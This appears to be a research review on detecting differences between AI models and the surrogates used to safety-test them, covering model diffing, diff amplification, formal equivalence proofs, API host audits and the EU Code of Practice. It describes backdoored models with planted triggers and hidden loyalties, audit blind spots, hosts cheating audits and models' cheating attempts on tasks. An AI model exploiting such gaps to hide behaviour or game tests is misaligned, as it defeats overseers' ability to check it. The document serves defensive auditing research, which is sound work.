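A single changed word in a language model's answer means little, so researchers look for patterns across many answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed. The method grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, for example that one model gives more dangerous advice. An AI judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating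 Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, using statistical tests on prompts that were not used to form the hypothesis.

Kempf and colleagues tried their method on two models with known changes. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method detected the model's harmful advice, although this appeared for only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). It also detected that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

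The other model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither the method nor a second one based on readable internal features found this assumption. The researchers later found that the model had never put the assumption into words in its answers to these prompts. Few of the prompts gave it a chance to, and even on those the behavior was rare and inconsistent.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

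If a behavior is merely rare, testers can exaggerate it until it becomes easy to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a language model's logits before and after further training:

amplified = after + α · (after − before)

The tester samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with both models. Suppose a model has only two options, and training raises the probability of the harmful one from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, amplification raises it to about 9%.

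Goodfire, an AI research company, tried this on three models:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted trigger, on prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first two rows count harmful answers to a single prompt, and the last counts answers containing the hostile phrase that the trigger was meant to produce. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers from the Llama model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones.

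The OLMo test used an early checkpoint as a surrogate for the finished model. Under ordinary sampling, the checkpoint refused the request every time, while the finished model complied once in 100 attempts. Amplification revealed this later compliance when one-twentieth of the training was complete. But the amplified compliance rate was four times the finished model's, and Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behavior is. The request was also mild, asking for something hurtful to say about a birthday party.

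In the third test, amplification revealed the planted behavior without the trigger because the behavior leaked slightly into ordinary answers. If training had left the logits unchanged on every input without the trigger, the difference in the formula would be zero and no value of α would reveal the behavior. Goodfire notes that both triggered models it tried leaked, though a perfectly triggered model would not.

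A tester could apply the same formula with the surrogate as "before" and the original as "after" to bring out behaviors that the surrogate lacks. This would require running the original and getting both models' logits for the same set of tokens, which is easier when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other than when they come from different families.

Larger tests use models that do not reveal their planted behaviors when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of these language models, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on them: one amplifies differences in logits, and the other keeps only the largest component of the singular value decomposition of each weight change. The second method greatly improved on earlier results for models trained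 on synthetic documents, but hardly helped with those trained on example conversations.

The logit method performed as well as the weight method. It could also use a reference model prompted to behave safely in place of the model from before fine-tuning. Ordinary text may be enough to reveal some changes, since *Diff Mining* reports that differences in logits on unrelated text indicate what a model was fine-tuned on.

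### Proving that two networks agree

A failed search does not rule out disagreement, but a proof can. Two networks are ε-equivalent over a region X of possible inputs if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X

The region contains infinitely many inputs, so a verification tool works with ranges of values. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2.1x lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and 2x lies between −2 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a possible difference of up to 4.1, because it ignores that both functions receive the same x. The true difference, 0.1x, never exceeds 0.1.

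Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid much of this loss by tracking the difference directly, layer by layer. Suppose matching layers have weights W and W′ and receive the values h and h′. Their outputs differ by

Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′

Both terms are small if the earlier layers nearly agree and the weights are close. Close weights make it easier to prove that two networks agree. For two identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that a network was equivalent to itself, which two leading tools designed for single networks could not do.

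ReLU complicates the calculation because it treats positive and negative values differently. When the resulting range is too wide, ReluDiff divides the input region and recalculates the range for each part. In the example, both functions become zero after ReLU when x is between −1 and 0, and they differ by 0.1x when x is between 0 and 1, so the bound is exact in both halves.

Paulsen and colleagues compared networks with copies whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements, and the other two tools each proved at most 413. The networks were small, with 300 to 4,096 hidden nodes. In one test on handwritten digits, every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 gray levels. For a network with 1,024 hidden nodes, ReluDiff proved all 100 statements in 78 seconds. For the network with 4,096 hidden nodes and a limit of 30 minutes per statement, it proved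 22 of 100 and took more than 39 hours in total.

Paulsen and others later developed NeuroDiff. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced a faster tool, VeryDiff, which uses shapes called zonotopes to track how each value depends on the inputs. On problems both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 43 times as fast as NeuroDiff for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 4.5 times as fast for digit-recognition networks.

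### When close outputs are not enough

ε-equivalence does not guarantee that two classifiers choose the same answer, because a small change in the scores can reverse a close decision. Top-1 equivalence requires the same answer everywhere in the region. Teuber and colleagues consider this typically impossible to prove over large regions, since pruning always changes some answers. They therefore propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the surrogate to match the original only where the original gives its answer a probability of at least δ.

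If the confidence threshold δ is 0.9, the original's top score must exceed every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The surrogate will then choose the same answer if each of its scores differs from the original's by less than 1.1. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 statements of this kind, compared with 18 for the best general-purpose tool. Some held only at a threshold of 99.99999%, which very few inputs meet.

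For a safety test, such a proof would mean that the surrogate makes every harmful decision that the original model makes with confidence in the region, though it could miss less confident ones. Checking either ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

A proof applies only to inputs inside its region. If someone has trained a digit classifier to change its answer when a corner of the image turns white, a proof that allows each pixel to change by 3 gray levels will not cover that trigger.

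### Proofs for language models

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two idealized Transformers accept exactly the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This is a worst-case result, and restricted problems can be much easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves that a small circuit for closing quotation marks behaves as specified on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. To make the proof possible, the researchers replaced part of a GPT-2-sized model with a readable program, so the proof does not apply to the unmodified GPT-2.

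Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove limits for one layer at a time. They studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of readable features. For a transcoder at layer k, they look for the smallest δ such that

|MLPₖ(h) − TCₖ(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in Hₖ

where TCₖ is the transcoder and Hₖ is a set of internal activations around those produced by rewordings of a sentence. An attack that searches for a large difference gives a lower limit on δ, and a verification tool gives an upper one.

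For GPT-2's first layer, the typical upper limit on the sparse autoencoder's error was below 1. An error of that size is substantial, because rewording a sentence could change the original model's activations by a similar amount. The upper and lower limits both rose in later layers, so the replacements became less faithful there, and looser proofs alone don't explain the rise.

The readable features can also mislead someone checking for danger. In one example, the features active on a request about growing a bacterial culture indicated a pathogen. When the request was reworded without changing its meaning, they indicated workplace culture. But some instability comes from the original model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time.

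Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the provable error, which fell by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 after the input was reworded.

These proofs would extend to the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the set of inputs assumed for the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed set was about five times too small. Even a complete chain of proofs would cover only rewordings of the sentences the tester had chosen.

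## Observations of deployed models and the rules for stand-ins

Developers release language models without proof that the version they tested behaves like the one people use. Besides its weights, a deployed product includes a system prompt (instructions the company adds to every conversation), filters, and settings such as the temperature. Testers who examine a version that differs in any of these are relying on a surrogate, perhaps without knowing it.

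### Earlier checkpoints and unguarded versions

OpenAI argued from similarity in its December 2024 system card for o1, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to the card's section *Scope of testing*, OpenAI evaluated both a near-final checkpoint and the December 5 release. Training after that checkpoint had improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI described these changes as incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and concluded that its earlier results still applied.

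This argument resembles the standard of close weights, but it uses training history instead of a measured distance. The experiments on fine-tuned copies give some reason for caution, since training on a few thousand examples of insecure code made some models broadly misaligned. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better, in which case testing the earlier checkpoint would make the release look safer than it was.

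It is unclear whether the two versions of o1 differed in this way. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a critical commentary, objects that most of the tests in the card were not run on the released model. It argues that many of the scores on tests of dangerous abilities are too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint, and contrasts them with more worrying results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and presumably had the final version. But METR ran different tests, so the contrast does not measure the difference between the versions.

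Lack of time is one reason to test an early version. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks". Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Unless the developer pauses training for those four weeks and delays the release, the testers finish with results for an outdated model.

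For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards. An unguarded version may answer requests that the released model refuses, so it would give false alarms about what ordinary users can obtain. It is more useful for measuring what the model can do, since refusals cannot hide an ability. Even with the final checkpoint, METR's estimate of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and counted attempts to cheat.

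### The same model through another interface

A dispute about voting information shows how the interface can matter. McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the November midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the figures from the Dewey Square Group, which tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

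Anthropic, which develops Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them comparable. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions directing people to accurate voting information as one of the company's safeguards. If that safeguard works only on the website, the website's answers to these questions could differ from the API's.

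The disagreement is partly about what "comparable" means. Similar error rates would be enough to defend the overall figure of one in three. But the two versions could still fail on different questions, as compressed copies and their originals often do, so predicting which voters would receive a wrong answer requires comparing their answers question by question.

NPR's own test of five chatbots shows that models can agree on the first question and differ later. All five declined to recommend candidates when first asked. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to users posing as a liberal and a conservative, while Gemini still declined. A tester who used Gemini as a surrogate for the other four would have seen perfect agreement on the first question but detected none of the later recommendations.

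The product can also change after a test. Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe a general problem in which companies change a model's weights, prompts, filters or settings without notice but keep its public name, so a safety evaluation may be tied to the name rather than to an identifiable system.

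### Comparing hosted models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Anyone with enough computing power can then compare a host's answers with those of the published model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. For each prompt, let y and y′ be two answers from the published model and z and z′ two answers from the host. The test estimates

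E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where k counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. The result is zero if the host's answers follow the same distribution as the published model's. Suppose each answer is a single word, and the published model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10%, while the host's version refuses 60% and complies 40%. Two answers match 82% of the time within the published model, 52% within the host's version and 58% between them, so the result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. To rule out chance, the test draws many pairs of samples from the published model alone and checks how often they differ by as much.

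With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected known changes such as quantization about three-quarters of the time (median power 77.4%). When the prompts came from Wikipedia, it also detected fine-tuning on computer code, more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Ordinary text can therefore reveal that a model has changed in an unrelated area, though not what the change is.

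Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one company) from nine companies in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's Llama weights and flagged the 11 that differed from both. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with coding and chat prompts. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say the company did not see the results before publication.

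Passing the test does not prove that two models are the same. Suppose one model answers AA or BB, and another answers AB or BA, each with equal probability. Both letters are equally common at each position, so the formula gives zero even though the models never produce the same answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. On one such service, two models called GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 failed the test on mathematics and science questions.

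Benchmark scores are a weaker check, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored almost the same as the full-precision originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest host could also cheat the audit by recognizing test prompts that look unusual and sending only those to the real model.

Honest hosts cause a different problem, because they too change a model's outputs through temperature settings, system prompts and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate such changes from the secret replacement of some answers by a cheaper model. It gives each answer a score

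z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is how surprising the answer is to the published model, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation expected if that model had written it. If s is 80, μ is 50 and σ is 8, then z is 3.75. The method first adjusts the temperature so that the scores average about zero, which removes shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

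The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. The table shows how often the method detected replacements for Qwen3.8-27B, based on 200 requests with the host's default settings.

| Replacement | 10% of answers replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, outside host | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |
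| Smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Model from another family | 100% | 100% |

In a separate short-answer setting, two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a 10% replacement once the researchers adjusted them to allow for honest settings. The previous release was the hardest to detect and is also the kind of model testers are most likely to use as a surrogate. The large difference between its two hosts suggests that serving settings can matter as much as the choice of model.

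*API-TAIL* treats an added system prompt as legitimate, which makes sense for customers checking whether they are getting the model they paid for. But a system prompt can change what a model refuses, so a host could pass the audit while its product behaves differently from the published model in a safety test.

### The EU's conditions for a stand-in

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when test results for one model can stand in for those of another. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, but xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the underlying legal duties become enforceable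 in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk. The reference model is the surrogate, and the new model is the original. The version of the Code published on July 10, 2025, has three conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. |
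| Benchmark scores | On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. Minor gains in capability do not matter if they do not materially increase the risk. |
| Known differences | No known difference in "relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations" could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other reason to expect one. |

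Affordances include access to tools. Another version of the text online omits architecture and affordances from the third condition, and requires the benchmarks to cover both general abilities and those relevant to the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also have enough information about the model and no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

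A developer whose new model meets the conditions can skip several duties:

- having independent outsiders evaluate the model before release
- giving outside evaluators free access to it after release
- updating its safety report to the EU's AI Office every six months, if the model meets the conditions for every identified risk
- publishing a summary of that report

The developer still has to evaluate the model itself, submit a report and justify the claim of similarity. The written exemptions are narrower than *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, suggests. In the talk's example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and then has very little left to do for the other two.

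The benchmark condition compares overall scores, which is a weaker test than comparing answers. Lower scores are relevant evidence when a danger depends on ability, such as helping to design a weapon, but they are little evidence of whether a model tends to misbehave. Nine of Kadadekar's quantized models kept their quality but refused far fewer harmful requests. The third condition would exclude such a model only if the developer knew about the lost refusals, which requires testing for them. None of the conditions requires measuring weight distance or comparing the two models on shifted inputs.

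### When a changed model needs new tests

Developers also have to decide whether old results still apply to a model they have changed. Under the Code, a developer must update its safety report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to more tools and more computation during use. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete the new report and a full risk assessment before the release. The Code sets no numerical threshold, so incremental training like o1's would require a new assessment only if the developer judged that it had materially weakened the earlier case.

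Each company that signs must also write a safety framework that states when it will run lighter tests during a model's development and use. It can base these points on elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or who has access, but must justify its choice, so the rules for retesting can differ between companies. METR (2025) offers a template for these frameworks, with sections on the timing of risk assessments and on similarly safe models.

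### Differences that leave no public record

Few comparisons between a tested version and a released one become public. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol involved sensitive information, so OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under the EU Code, companies send their full safety reports to the AI Office but can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summaries. The known cases may therefore not be typical.

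Public use exposes a model to many more inputs than a test can, but someone still has to notice the rare failures. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week to learn how people used Claude for politics. A random sample of that size would probably contain no example of a harmful behavior that occurs once in a million conversations. If nobody had yet used the phrase that triggers the behavior, the records of both the tested version and the released one would show no harm, just as the records of two harmless models would.
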